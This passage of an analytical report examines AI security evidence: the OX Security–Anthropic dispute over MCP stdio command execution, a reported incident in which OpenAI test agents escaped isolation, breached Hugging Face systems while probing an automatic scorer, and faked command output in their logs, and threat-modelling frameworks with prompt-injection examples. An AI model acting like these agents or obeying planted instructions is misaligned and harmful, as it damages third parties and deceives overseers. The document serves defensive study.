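The dispute concerns stdio, a way for an MCP client to start a server as a program on its own machine. The client's settings contain the command that starts the server. OX Security found that the official SDKs run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after running the command. An application that lets strangers fill in this setting therefore lets them run commands on its computer. OX ran commands this way on six live services.

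Anthropic's reasons are known mainly through OX. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic told the researchers it saw no valid vulnerability because the user must explicitly approve the change to the settings file. OX also reports that Anthropic considers the design a secure default and expects developers to check their input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic has said only "expected" on the record and didn't answer a request for comment.

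The point about approval applies to code editors, where an agent proposes a new setting and the developer can refuse it, but not to a web service where a visitor can supply the command directly. It also didn't hold for the editor Windsurf, where, according to OX, a planted instruction changed the settings and ran a command without further action by the user. OX lists both Windsurf and Cursor as open to such "zero-click" attacks in one place, but elsewhere calls Windsurf the only editor that needed no user interaction.

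The argument about developers' responsibility is stronger. In its own technical account, OX labels a fixed command "intended behavior" and a command taken from user input "bad practice". By that description, the immediate mistake is in the applications. OX replies that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the danger, and that one change to the SDKs would protect them all. The number of projects that made the same mistake supports OX's reply, as OX made more than 30 disclosures to affected projects.

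flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, lists four changes that OX proposed:

- run only servers described in a fixed manifest, so that nobody can supply an arbitrary command
- block high-risk programs by default
- require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before a command can contain variable input
- have marketplaces demand security manifests signed by verified developers.

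OX's own findings are evidence against relying on a list of permitted or blocked programs. The agent-building tool Flowise already allowed only certain commands, but OX bypassed the restriction in one step because a permitted program could start others. This supports what VentureBeat calls Anthropic's strongest technical counterargument, that filtering would either break the connection method or move the attack one layer down. A "dangerous mode" avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on recognising harmful commands. It would warn careless developers, though it wouldn't stop them. The developers of mcpc, a command-line client for MCP, proposed a similar safeguard. When a user connects to all the servers in a settings file at once, mcpc would skip the stdio servers unless the user asks for them.

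After the exchange, Anthropic updated its security policy, which according to ITPro now advises caution with stdio and makes developers responsible for securing their code. The Model Context Protocol project's undated disclosure page also warns that the SDK's "stdio transport is not a sandbox." The page's explicit exclusion covers only cases where the client or the server crashes or blocks the other, so it doesn't settle OX's complaint. According to the security firm Cantina, the project's guidance already treats setting up local servers as a risk that calls for consent and sandboxing. Anthropic and OX therefore both recognize the danger but disagree about who must deal with it.

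### What the dispute left in the public record

OX announced ten CVEs, all for applications that use MCP and none for MCP itself. The CVE Program's rules call for separate identifiers if developers can use the specification securely, as Anthropic says they can. Someone who reads only the CVE records could take the flaws for separate mistakes in unrelated products. OX's table lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz, so it contains only nine different identifiers. One of those entries is probably a typing error.

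The reported scale of the problem grew from one document to the next. OX's report counts more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total". Its summary sheet, OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, changes this upper limit to "200K+ exposed servers". BD TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* then describes more than 200,000 public servers as potentially exposed, nearly 30 times the number OX reported as publicly accessible. The summary sheet also gives the number of downloads as over 150 million in its title and over 50 million in its text. Downloads are a poor measure of exposure because one developer may download a package many times, and most programs that use it may never pass a stranger's input to the setting.

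Both companies have an interest in how people see the matter. A flaw in MCP would reflect badly on Anthropic and require it to change software that many others rely on. OX's page of findings also advertises its products that detect the risky settings. The SDKs are open source, so readers can run the code to see what it does without having to trust either company. Anthropic knows more about why it chose the design, but that doesn't settle who should bear the risk.

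The vendor of a hosted agent usually holds the only evidence of whether anyone exploited a flaw. Its claim that nobody did is more credible if an independent investigator has seen the server logs, or if the vendor describes how long it kept the logs and what it searched for.

Vendors' admissions deserve more weight than their reassurances, though admissions can also serve the vendor's interests. Piao and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that model security issues are not flaws it can fix directly. This admission reflects badly on the company's main product, so the technical claim is credible. But it also gives OpenAI a reason not to pay for reports of such issues. An assessor can accept that the model remains open to attack without agreeing that the problem should stay out of the vulnerability record.

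## Incident reports and databases of AI flaws

An incident report can show that an attack happened, which systems it reached and under what conditions. A CVE record doesn't have to show any of this, because a flaw qualifies for an identifier even if nobody has exploited the flaw.

Incident reports are much weaker evidence of how common an event is. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has documented 44 cases in which leading AI companies' agents did things their users didn't want, escaped from a test environment or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar failures went unnoticed or how many runs went well.

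One of the best-documented cases is the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerabilities, with some safeguards turned off, when agents that should have had no internet access broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. On 26 August, OpenAI and a group of outside investigators each published a report.

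### Two reports on one incident

OpenAI's technical report draws on records of its own systems and files that the agents left behind. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after a breach it announced on 16 July, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies had identified the same event from separate records, which is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged, helped validate key findings.

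The outside investigators were two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and couldn't run the research model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

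| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July 2026 | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the data from 7 July or later |
| Main findings | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories | About 1,200 agents communicated without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack |
| Models involved | Mainly an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role | About 95% of the agents used the research model and 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol |
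| Why the agents did it | They were trying to complete their test tasks and thought Hugging Face might hold relevant material | They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers |

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the extent of the breach was outside their agreed scope. Their work therefore does not corroborate OpenAI's count of affected workers or its assurance that the incident did not affect customer data.

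OpenAI's report gives more detail about the weeks before the attack. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July they found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that led to the breach began the next day. These admissions are credible because they make OpenAI look bad. Wijk and colleagues couldn't have reported them because OpenAI's response to the incident was also outside their scope.

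### What outside access added

OpenAI first gave the outside investigators about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Partly because the investigators noted gaps in this evidence in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts found by a simpler and broader search. To check for missing agents, the investigators took 100 random messages and tried to find the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

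They also found false evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, where agents had replaced the real output of a command with something else. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. An investigator who relies on an agent's log should therefore compare it with records the agent couldn't change.

OpenAI set the dates for the investigation and could redact any non-public information. It allowed thirty verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth about $400,000. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

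A more serious weakness is that the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, because three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. In one case the model failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if it had lied. Their statements about particular messages, which a person can read, are therefore more reliable than their statements about most of the agents' goals.

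About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the exchange, but these numbers don't give a reliable rate for other agents. The agents influenced one another, so they weren't 1,200 independent cases. Many also had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of its targets have this problem. A customer's agent with ordinary safeguards and a feasible task could behave very differently.

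### The CVE records that followed

The incident led to CVE records, but they describe flaws in other companies' software, not the models' behaviour. Most concern Artifactory, a store for software packages that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Artifactory's maker, JFrog, is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), a blog post of 27 July, connects the incident to flaws that OpenAI's models found in Artifactory and refers customers to JFrog's advisories.

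JFrog's advisory table lists 13 flaws published that day, and none of their summaries mention the incident. According to the news article *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, at least three of the CVE records name OpenAI researchers as the finders, but neither company had confirmed that these were the flaws the agents exploited. Two of the 13 summaries, one about an unchecked signature on an administrator's token and the other about unsafe handling of package data, closely match OpenAI's later account. The match is persuasive, but it is based only on comparing descriptions.

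CVE-2026-66384 is firmly linked to exploitation by agents. OpenAI names it as a flaw that agents exploited from 9 July, but says this activity did not contribute to the breach of Hugging Face. JFrog published the flaw on 12 August and rated it medium. Lutra Security's *Authenticated users may write data outside the intended Docker cache path* (2026) reproduces the record, which has a CVSS score of 5.3 and credits an OpenAI researcher. Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (2026) reports that CISA had added the flaw to its KEV catalog of exploited vulnerabilities by 28 August. CISA also added CVE-2026-53362, a Linux flaw that agents had used on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

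OpenAI's account of what the agents did includes only these two CVE identifiers, and neither flaw was part of the chain of events that led to the breach. OpenAI gives no identifier for the flaws in Hugging Face's hosted service. A reader who started with the KEV catalog would learn that attackers had exploited two products, but could easily miss the best-known event connected with them.

Another July record shows how little such an entry may reveal about whether a flaw was used. MITRE's *Potential path traversal leading to unauthorized file writes* (2026) is the official copy of CVE-2026-65921, which also credits an OpenAI researcher. CISA's assessment, made 48 minutes after JFrog published the record, lists exploitation as "none". That may be correct, since nobody has shown that the agents used this flaw, but an assessment made so early mostly reflects what was publicly known that day. NIST's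 *CVE-2026-66014 Detail* (2026), the NVD page for a third flaw, has no score from NIST.

The incident also led people to look harder for flaws in Artifactory. JFrog's table lists 43 flaws published between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with 20 from December 2021 to January 2026. Like the jump in disclosures after Project Glasswing, the increase probably reflects more searching rather than worse software.

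JFrog also claims that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". This is hard to interpret because JFrog doesn't say which event it means. According to OpenAI's chronology, OpenAI reported a first flaw on 6 July and agents were exploiting another within days, but JFrog's table dates the fix for CVE-2026-66384 to August. JFrog may have sent OpenAI fixes privately before then.

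### The AI Incident Database, AVID and MITRE

Few incidents get an investigation like this one. Most of the information the public can search is in collections that people compile from news stories, submissions and existing records. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, three of which keep their own collections.

| | AI Incident Database | AVID | MITRE ATLAS incident form |
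|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | An incident, with one or more reports attached | A vulnerability or a report | An incident that someone submits |
| Scope | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities and hazards | Incidents |
| Required fields | 7 of 19 | 6 of 13 to 19 | 15 of 53 |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | No | No |
| Public disclosure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sharing with other organisations | No | No | Yes |

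The AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four per incident, according to figures that Krawczyk and colleagues take from an MIT tracker. The database separates reports from incidents, which prevents a common counting error, because ten articles about the same event count as one incident. It also uses the term "variants" for similar events that involve the same systems.

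An allegation is enough for an entry, and the database lists the deployer as "alleged". Readers can check the attached reports, but these are often press articles, and several may repeat one company's statement. The database is also more likely to include events that interest journalists. If a README leads an agent to leak a developer's private key and the developer quietly replaces the key, there will probably be no article and no entry.

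Some entries have extra labels that make them more useful as evidence. One set, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, requires an identifiable victim, a harmful event, an AI system and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Another set, GMF, covers the technical causes of failures. Its annotators can state how confident they are and quote the text that supports a label. Most entries lack these optional labels.

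In March 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities in AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023, and only 10 reports. They describe reports as concrete incidents, but their own example doesn't fit that description because the entry identifies no victim or harmful event. It records a measurable fault in a language model, which judged the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country.

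The count of 10 reports is almost certainly out of date. A newer entry from AVID (2026) has the number R1595. If AVID numbers its reports consecutively within each year, it has added at least 1,595 in 2026. The entry restates CVE-2024-6915, an older flaw in Artifactory. AVID includes it because Artifactory distributes models and other components to AI systems, so a flaw in it could compromise them. By that standard, much ordinary software belongs in an AI database. The entry cites the NVD, so it is easy to check but is not independent evidence of the flaw.

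MITRE's ATLAS, modelled on MITRE ATT&CK, catalogues the techniques attackers use against AI systems. Its incident form is the longest of the twelve that Longpre and colleagues compared. A detailed account from a named organisation may be better evidence than a short news story. But MITRE shares the reports it receives with other organisations and offers no route to public disclosure, so outside assessors cannot read or count them.

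### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

A researcher who finds a flaw in several models may have to fill in a different form for each developer and more forms for the public databases. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source system, to replace these forms with one report.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because sending the material can itself be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions follow.

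The FLARE-AI form requires only six fields, and its longest version has 30. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the user's location. Most existing forms collect only the model's name. FLARE-AI also has fields for the type of flaw, using lists from the OWASP Foundation, and the type of harm, using categories from AIAAIC, another collection of AI incidents.

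The result is a file that both people and programs can read. Reporters can simply download it, or send it to recipients they choose from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. In the README example, one report could go to the maintainer of the file server, the maker of the agent and the developer of the model. FLARE-AI doesn't store or publish reports, so an assessor will find one only if a recipient makes it public.

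Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Security researchers among them used early versions of the FLARE-AI form to report real flaws they had already found. They complained about ambiguous terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and its developers fixed these problems. The sessions are good evidence that experts could identify faults in the form, but they don't show that it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring those effects to future work.

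Several authors work for organisations that collect or receive AI flaw reports, including Google, CERT and the Responsible AI Collaborative. This probably helps with adoption, but it also means that few of them are neutral about their conclusion that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" software vulnerability reporting. They offer no measurement to support that claim.

### Separate AI reports or a broader CVE system

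Separate reporting is most justified for flaws that aren't confined to one version of one product. JFrog could describe the faults in Artifactory and release a new version, but no CVE record describes the agents' tendency to go beyond their assigned tasks. Models can also cause harm unrelated to security, such as discrimination. Some attacks work on models from several companies, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors. A researcher who reports such an attack to only one developer may leave the others exposed.

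Supporters of a broader CVE system can point out that CVE already has hundreds of CNAs, common rules and identifiers that companies' scanners recognise. A new system would have to build all this again, and meanwhile people would have to search one more place. AVID's copy of the Artifactory flaw, for example, adds another identifier for a flaw that already had one. The existing rule for undecided CNAs also allows for borderline AI flaws.

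Extending the CVE system to every undesirable AI output would make it less useful. Most people consult a CVE record to find out whether they are affected and what to install. They could learn neither from an entry for a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions. NIST also already lacks the capacity to add severity scores and other details to most new records.

It is more practical to keep faults in a named product in the CVE system, including faults that let an agent do damage, and to report model behaviour and actual incidents separately. Longpre and colleagues seem to want something similar, as they designed their reports to work with CVE and CWE and call for closer ties with CERT, CISA and MITRE.

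Neither system would solve the problem of verifying claims. A form can collect claims quickly, but testing those about Hugging Face required access to private transcripts and a great deal of computing. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models involved. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model in their investigation. Investigations of this kind are feasible for only a few cases a year, so most entries in any large collection will remain unverified.

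Linking incident reports and vulnerability records would take much less work. CVE records can already include extra references. EchoLeak's, for example, links to Aim Labs' account. JFrog could add OpenAI's report to the record for CVE-2026-66384, and OpenAI could publish any identifiers assigned to the flaws its agents used against Hugging Face.

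## The Cloud Security Alliance: MAESTRO and its research notes

CVE records and incident reports describe flaws and attacks that people have already found. A company about to deploy a new agent may have neither, so it has to work out in advance what could go wrong. Security specialists call this threat modelling. MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is a threat-modelling method for AI agents. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit whose AI safety working groups he co-chairs.

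Version 1 of MAESTRO is a blog post by a single author, Huang. It reports no experiment and no real attack, so its lists of threats are Huang's expert judgement. Other writers treat MAESTRO as the Alliance's own work, which makes the lists sound more official than they are. For example, *ATAG* (2025), which proposes a way to assess threats to agents by mapping possible attacks, lists it as "CSA's MAESTRO".

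### The case against older methods

Huang compares MAESTRO with six older methods. The best known is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*, an article from a security consultancy. An analyst draws the parts of a system and the data that flows between them, then checks each for six kinds of threat:

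- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering with data
- repudiation, or denying an action afterwards
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining permissions that one shouldn't have.

Huang accepts that STRIDE is a good starting point but objects that it has no categories for attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data, and that it is poorly suited to agents that act on their own or interact with each other. He finds similar gaps in the other five methods. For example, LINDDUN covers only privacy, and OCTAVE works only at the level of the whole organisation.

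The claim about missing categories is the weaker part of this case. Poisoning training data is a form of data tampering, which Huang himself lists among the threats that STRIDE can identify. STRIDE does lack a reminder to look at the training data. Huang also doesn't apply STRIDE and MAESTRO to the same system to see what each would miss.

Bishop Fox gives a better reason. STRIDE works well when each part of a system has a fixed role, but an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once. One part of the system may trust the agent while another has to treat it as a possible attacker. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) makes a related point about trust boundaries, the places where data passes between parts of a system with different levels of trust. These are mostly known in advance in ordinary software, but in an agent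 they depend on what the model does while it runs.

This argument depends on how much freedom the agent has. Bishop Fox starts with a simple assistant for business travel that only looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles in an internal database. Replacing the assistant with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats, so STRIDE is enough. Bishop Fox argues for another method only once the assistant can buy tickets.

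### A booking agent in seven layers

In Bishop Fox's second version, an employee asks the agent to buy the cheapest flights between two cities for a named colleague. The agent can contact airlines and other vendors and use the company's approval system, travel policies, employee data and list of preferred vendors. The table shows Huang's seven layers, one threat he lists for each, and the problem Bishop Fox describes for the booking agent.

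| Layer | One of Huang's threats | Bishop Fox's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | A hidden trigger makes the model misbehave | Employees send more requests than the computing resources can handle |
| 2. Data Operations | An attacker alters stored data | Text planted in a company file convinces the agent that a purchase has approval |
| 3. Agent Frameworks | A software library contains malicious code | A compromised library lets an attacker run code on the server |
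| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | An attacker plants code in the container that runs the agent | An attacker takes over the cloud machine and buys flights with its stored keys |
| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Logs expose sensitive data | The agent sends employee data to a vendor while looking for a price |
| 6. Security and Compliance | An attacker evades AI agents that do security work | An agent with too many permissions changes an approval |
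| 7. Agent Ecosystem | An attacker changes the agent's goal | A vendor's reply contains text that tells the agent to skip approval |

The two right-hand columns don't always match. Huang's fifth layer concerns monitoring tools, but the agent in Bishop Fox's example leaks data during an ordinary price search. The sixth layer is harder to use. Huang describes it as a vertical layer that brings security controls into all the others, yet all seven threats he lists there concern AI agents used as security tools, which a company whose only agent books flights doesn't have. Bishop Fox lists excessive permissions under the sixth layer, but later in the same article calls them a Layer 4 issue.

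Huang lists 50 threats across the seven layers, but some are repeated, such as denial of service, which appears in four. None of the seven lists names prompt injection. Huang mentions it only in a later part of the post on types of agent, where it means a prompt that an attacker writes to get a chatbot past its safety filters. An instruction hidden in a vendor's reply, or in the README from the earlier example, reaches the agent by another route. An assessor can file it under goal manipulation or tool misuse in Layer 7, but only if they already know to look for it.

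Huang separately lists five threats that cross layers: supply chain attacks, lateral movement from one part of the system to another, privilege escalation, data leakage, and "goal misalignment cascades", in which one agent's corrupted goal spreads to others. In his example, an attacker breaks into the container infrastructure (Layer 4) and plants false data in the agent's data store (Layer 2), which corrupts the model at its next update (Layer 1).

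An attack on the booking agent takes a shorter chain of steps. A vendor's reply contains the hidden instruction, and the model follows it. Because the agent can write to the approval database, it records an approval that nobody gave, then buys an expensive ticket. An assessor who looked only at the database might consider the write permission a minor convenience and miss that it allows an instruction in a vendor's reply to lead to a purchase.

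An assessment with version 1 has six steps. The assessor divides the system among the layers, goes through each layer's threats, and looks for threats that cross layers. The assessor then rates each threat by likelihood and impact and plans countermeasures, which for the booking agent could mean read-only access to approvals and a fixed spending limit. The last step is to put these in place and keep watching for new threats.

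The fourth step is the least developed. Huang tells assessors to use a "risk matrix" but doesn't provide one. Microsoft and NIST disagreed about EchoLeak even though both used the detailed questions of CVSS, so assessors with no common scale will probably disagree more.

### Version 2 and the meaning of "Layer 5"

The Alliance released a second version on 22 June 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026) describes ten layers in three domains, with cross-cutting layers for governance, safety, monitoring and identity management. These layers enforce central control over what the organisation trusts an agent to do. The domains follow a reference architecture in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), released the same day:

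| Layers | Domain |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge |
| 4–7 | Agency, Environment, and Execution |
| 8–10 | Governance and Accountability |

The Alliance's public summaries name the domains but not the ten layers, so only the domain names hint at where the original seven layers went. Foundation models and data operations probably remain among the first three layers, and deployment infrastructure, formerly Layer 4, has probably joined them. Agent frameworks have probably moved from Layer 3 into the second domain. The old monitoring and security layers most resemble the third domain. That domain has only three layers for the four cross-cutting subjects, so either one layer covers two of them or one subject belongs elsewhere.

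Version 2's page still had an "Open Peer Review" tag in September 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance uses open peer review to collect comments on its research before publication, so the layers could still change. Anyone who cites version 2 should give the date of the copy they used.

A work from before 22 June 2026 that cites MAESTRO must mean version 1. For example, *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* (Huang, 2026), dated 17 days before that, assigns threats to version 1's seven layers. For later works, the number of layers usually shows which version is meant.

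A layer's number is a poor reference even within version 1, because secondary accounts change the list. In Huang's post, Layer 5 is Evaluation and Observability. Gamut's documentation swaps layers 5 and 6, so its Layer 5 is Security and Compliance. ai-blackteam's *CSA MAESTRO* inserts Tool Integration as Layer 4, makes Deployment Infrastructure Layer 5, and has no separate layer for evaluation. In version 2, Layer 5 falls somewhere in the domain for agency and execution. A finding "at MAESTRO Layer 5" therefore means little unless the writer also names the layer and the version.

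### OWASP's guides and MITRE ATLAS

The OWASP Foundation, whose list of language model risks Shifat and colleagues used to label advisories, also published a taxonomy of agent threats in February 2025 and a guide to threat modelling for multi-agent systems that April. A playbook from the agentic-threat-modeling project combines the guide with MAESTRO. It uses MAESTRO's layers to show where to look for OWASP's numbered threats, T1 to T15. A matrix marks the layers where each threat is of primary or secondary importance.

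The playbook continues the numbering up to T47 and adds 12 "blindspot" threats. Its maintainers warn that these extra identifiers are local to the project and may differ from future OWASP releases. The original taxonomy does not include 32 of the 47 numbered threats, so someone who sees T20 cited in a report could easily assume that OWASP defined it.

Agreement between OWASP and the Alliance on a threat is also weaker support than it seems, because one may have taken the threat from the other. Huang is a core contributor to OWASP's list for language model applications, according to the biography under his post, and the Alliance's 2026 architecture incorporates OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

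The Top 10 for Agentic Applications is quicker to use than MAESTRO because an assessor can check whether each of the ten risks applies to the booking agent without first dividing the system into layers. MAESTRO, however, gives the assessor a reason to connect a vendor's reply with the approval database. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to an agent that monitors networks, criticises OWASP for treating vulnerabilities in isolation and missing behaviour that emerges among several agents. That criticism concerns OWASP's older list for language model applications, so it may not apply to the agentic one.

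MITRE ATLAS groups attack techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage. Version 5.4.0 contains 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques, 32 mitigations and 42 case studies, according to a guide by the software company Augment Code. An assessor who used MAESTRO to find that someone could alter the booking agent's memory could then use ATLAS to see how attackers do such things. The ATLAS case studies also link the catalogue to particular attacks, whereas version 1 of MAESTRO illustrates its threats only with invented examples, if at all.

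*ATAG* concluded in June 2025 that ATLAS mainly addressed traditional machine learning. That judgement is out of date, because MITRE has since worked with the security research group Zenity Labs to expand ATLAS's coverage of agents.

### Whether assessors find more threats or agree with each other

Testing MAESTRO would be fairly simple. Researchers could give two groups of assessors the same description of an agent, have one group use STRIDE and the other use MAESTRO, and compare their findings with a list of threats that experts had confirmed. They would also need to count false alarms, because a method with 50 prompts will probably produce more findings, both correct and incorrect. If several assessors in each group worked alone, the researchers could also measure how closely their findings agreed. A brief search found no such test, though one may exist.

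Several works apply MAESTRO to a particular kind of system. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) applies it to applications built with Google's protocol for communication between agents, and *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) applies it to agents that operate a web browser. These works are good evidence that people can fit different agents into the seven layers, but they don't show that STRIDE, or an experienced analyst with no framework, would have missed the same threats. Praise from users doesn't show this either. For example, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber calls the seven layers "particularly useful", but this is an opinion about the method and doesn't measure its results.

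Published applications give a discouraging first impression of how well users agree on which layer a threat belongs to. Stolen or exposed access keys, for example, appear in several layers. Leath and Huang describe a key written into the code as a compromise of the foundation layer, Layer 1. Bishop Fox puts stolen keys in Layer 4, *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* puts them in Layer 6, and Huang's 2026 article lists credential theft under both 4 and 6. Prompt injection is also placed inconsistently. Leath and Huang put it in Layer 1, Huang's article in Layers 1 and 3, and Bishop Fox in Layer 7.

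Some of this variation is legitimate, since the agents differ and a key can leak in several ways. The works also weren't designed to test agreement. But Huang wrote or co-wrote two of them, so unfamiliarity with the framework can't explain all the differences.

The layer assigned to an exposed key hardly matters if everyone finds the key and replaces it. Bishop Fox takes this view and considers the best threat model to be the one that improves security, even if it follows a framework loosely. The layer matters more when someone uses the results as evidence, because a table that counts findings by MAESTRO layer, for one agent or many, may mostly show how each assessor interprets the layers.

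### Is MAESTRO practical?

An obvious objection to MAESTRO is the amount of work it requires. *Decoding Mastro*, from Tarandach, Coles and Romeo's security podcast, discusses the framework's possible complexity for developers. An assessor has 50 listed threats to consider before reaching the ones that cross layers. The seven layers form 21 pairs that could interact, and the ten layers of version 2 form 45. The playbook's full process has ten phases, while Huang's has six steps.

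Leath and Huang concede that adoption has been poor. Most teams that Leath has worked with read about MAESTRO, agreed with it and went back to their usual code scanners. Leath and Huang propose automating the work with TITO, an open-source tool that reads an agent's code and assigns the threats it finds to layers.

They tried TITO on an assistant that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds it found 24 assets, 169 data flows and 9 threats. The most severe was an exposed key, which they admit any scanner would catch. They consider it more important that a user's text went to the model unchecked, and that the model's output went straight to the five tools without any check of permissions. An ordinary scanner would flag the line of code that runs a command, but it wouldn't show that a model chooses the command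 after reading untrusted text. The assistant also stored its conversations, so an injected instruction could still influence it later.

This example shows persuasively why chains matter, but it is weak evidence for the seven layers. Leath and Huang don't compare TITO with another tool on the same code, or report how many threats it missed or how many false alarms it raised. An analyst could also trace the chain without the layers, because it consists of data flows. Leath and Huang place the chain's last part in Layer 4, which they describe as interaction with tools and the environment, but in Huang's original post Layer 4 is the infrastructure agents run on. They say TITO concentrates on Layers 1 to 3 because code contains little information about the others. An assessor who relies on TITO still has to examine deployment, monitoring, compliance and the wider ecosystem by other means.

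Leath and Huang scanned dozens of agents and report that every agent with access to tools had critical findings. If that holds generally, a critical finding doesn't help a buyer choose between two such agents. One setup they recommend, in which TITO scans all the code after each proposed change and blocks the change if it finds a critical threat, would also block every change to an agent with tools. Their other setup avoids this by reporting only the threats that a change introduces, and it seems more useful. A developer who gives the booking agent write access to approvals, for example, would get a warning about that permission before it takes effect.

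The agentic-threat-modeling project offers a 30-minute version of the process in response to the complaint about complexity. Its playbook can also be used as instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which interviews the user and writes the threat model. The agent identifies the threats and proposes countermeasures, and the user then reviews them. This saves time, but the result may reflect a language model's judgement more than an expert's. A threat model written this way should name the language model used and the person who checked its work.

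STRIDE or a top ten list is probably enough for an agent that only looks things up. The extra work of MAESTRO is easier to justify when an agent reads text from outsiders and can also spend money, change records or run commands. A completed MAESTRO assessment shows that somebody considered certain threats, but not that the agent has a particular flaw or that the assessor found every threat. The Coalition for Secure AI has a narrower threat model that covers only MCP.

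### CSA Labs' research notes

CSA Labs' research notes are separate from the framework. According to the notes, their authors wrote them with AI assistance and the Alliance has not officially reviewed them, so the Alliance's name on a note does not mean that it endorses the contents. A bibliography can list Huang's 2025 post, the 2026 draft and a Labs note all under "Cloud Security Alliance", although the first is a signed blog post, the second is a draft under review and the third has had no official review.

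A Labs note can still be a convenient way to find sources. An assessor using a claim from one should open the source it cites, check that the source supports the claim, and cite that source directly. CVE numbers, dates and counts are the easiest details to check. Checking is particularly important for text written with a language model, because the model can cite a real source for a statement it doesn't support. People make the same kind of mistake without AI, as when a later article inflated OX Security's count of public servers.

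Such a check finds two attribution problems in Augment Code's guide, which is not a Labs note. The guide attributes to the Alliance the view that security intuition breaks down most dramatically at Layer 7. The wording is accurate, but it comes from a blog post signed by Leath and Huang. The guide also credits that post, from February 2026, with adding implementation and continuous monitoring to MAESTRO, but Huang's original post had included "Implementation and Monitoring" as its sixth step a year earlier.

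## The Coalition for Secure AI and its taxonomy of MCP threats

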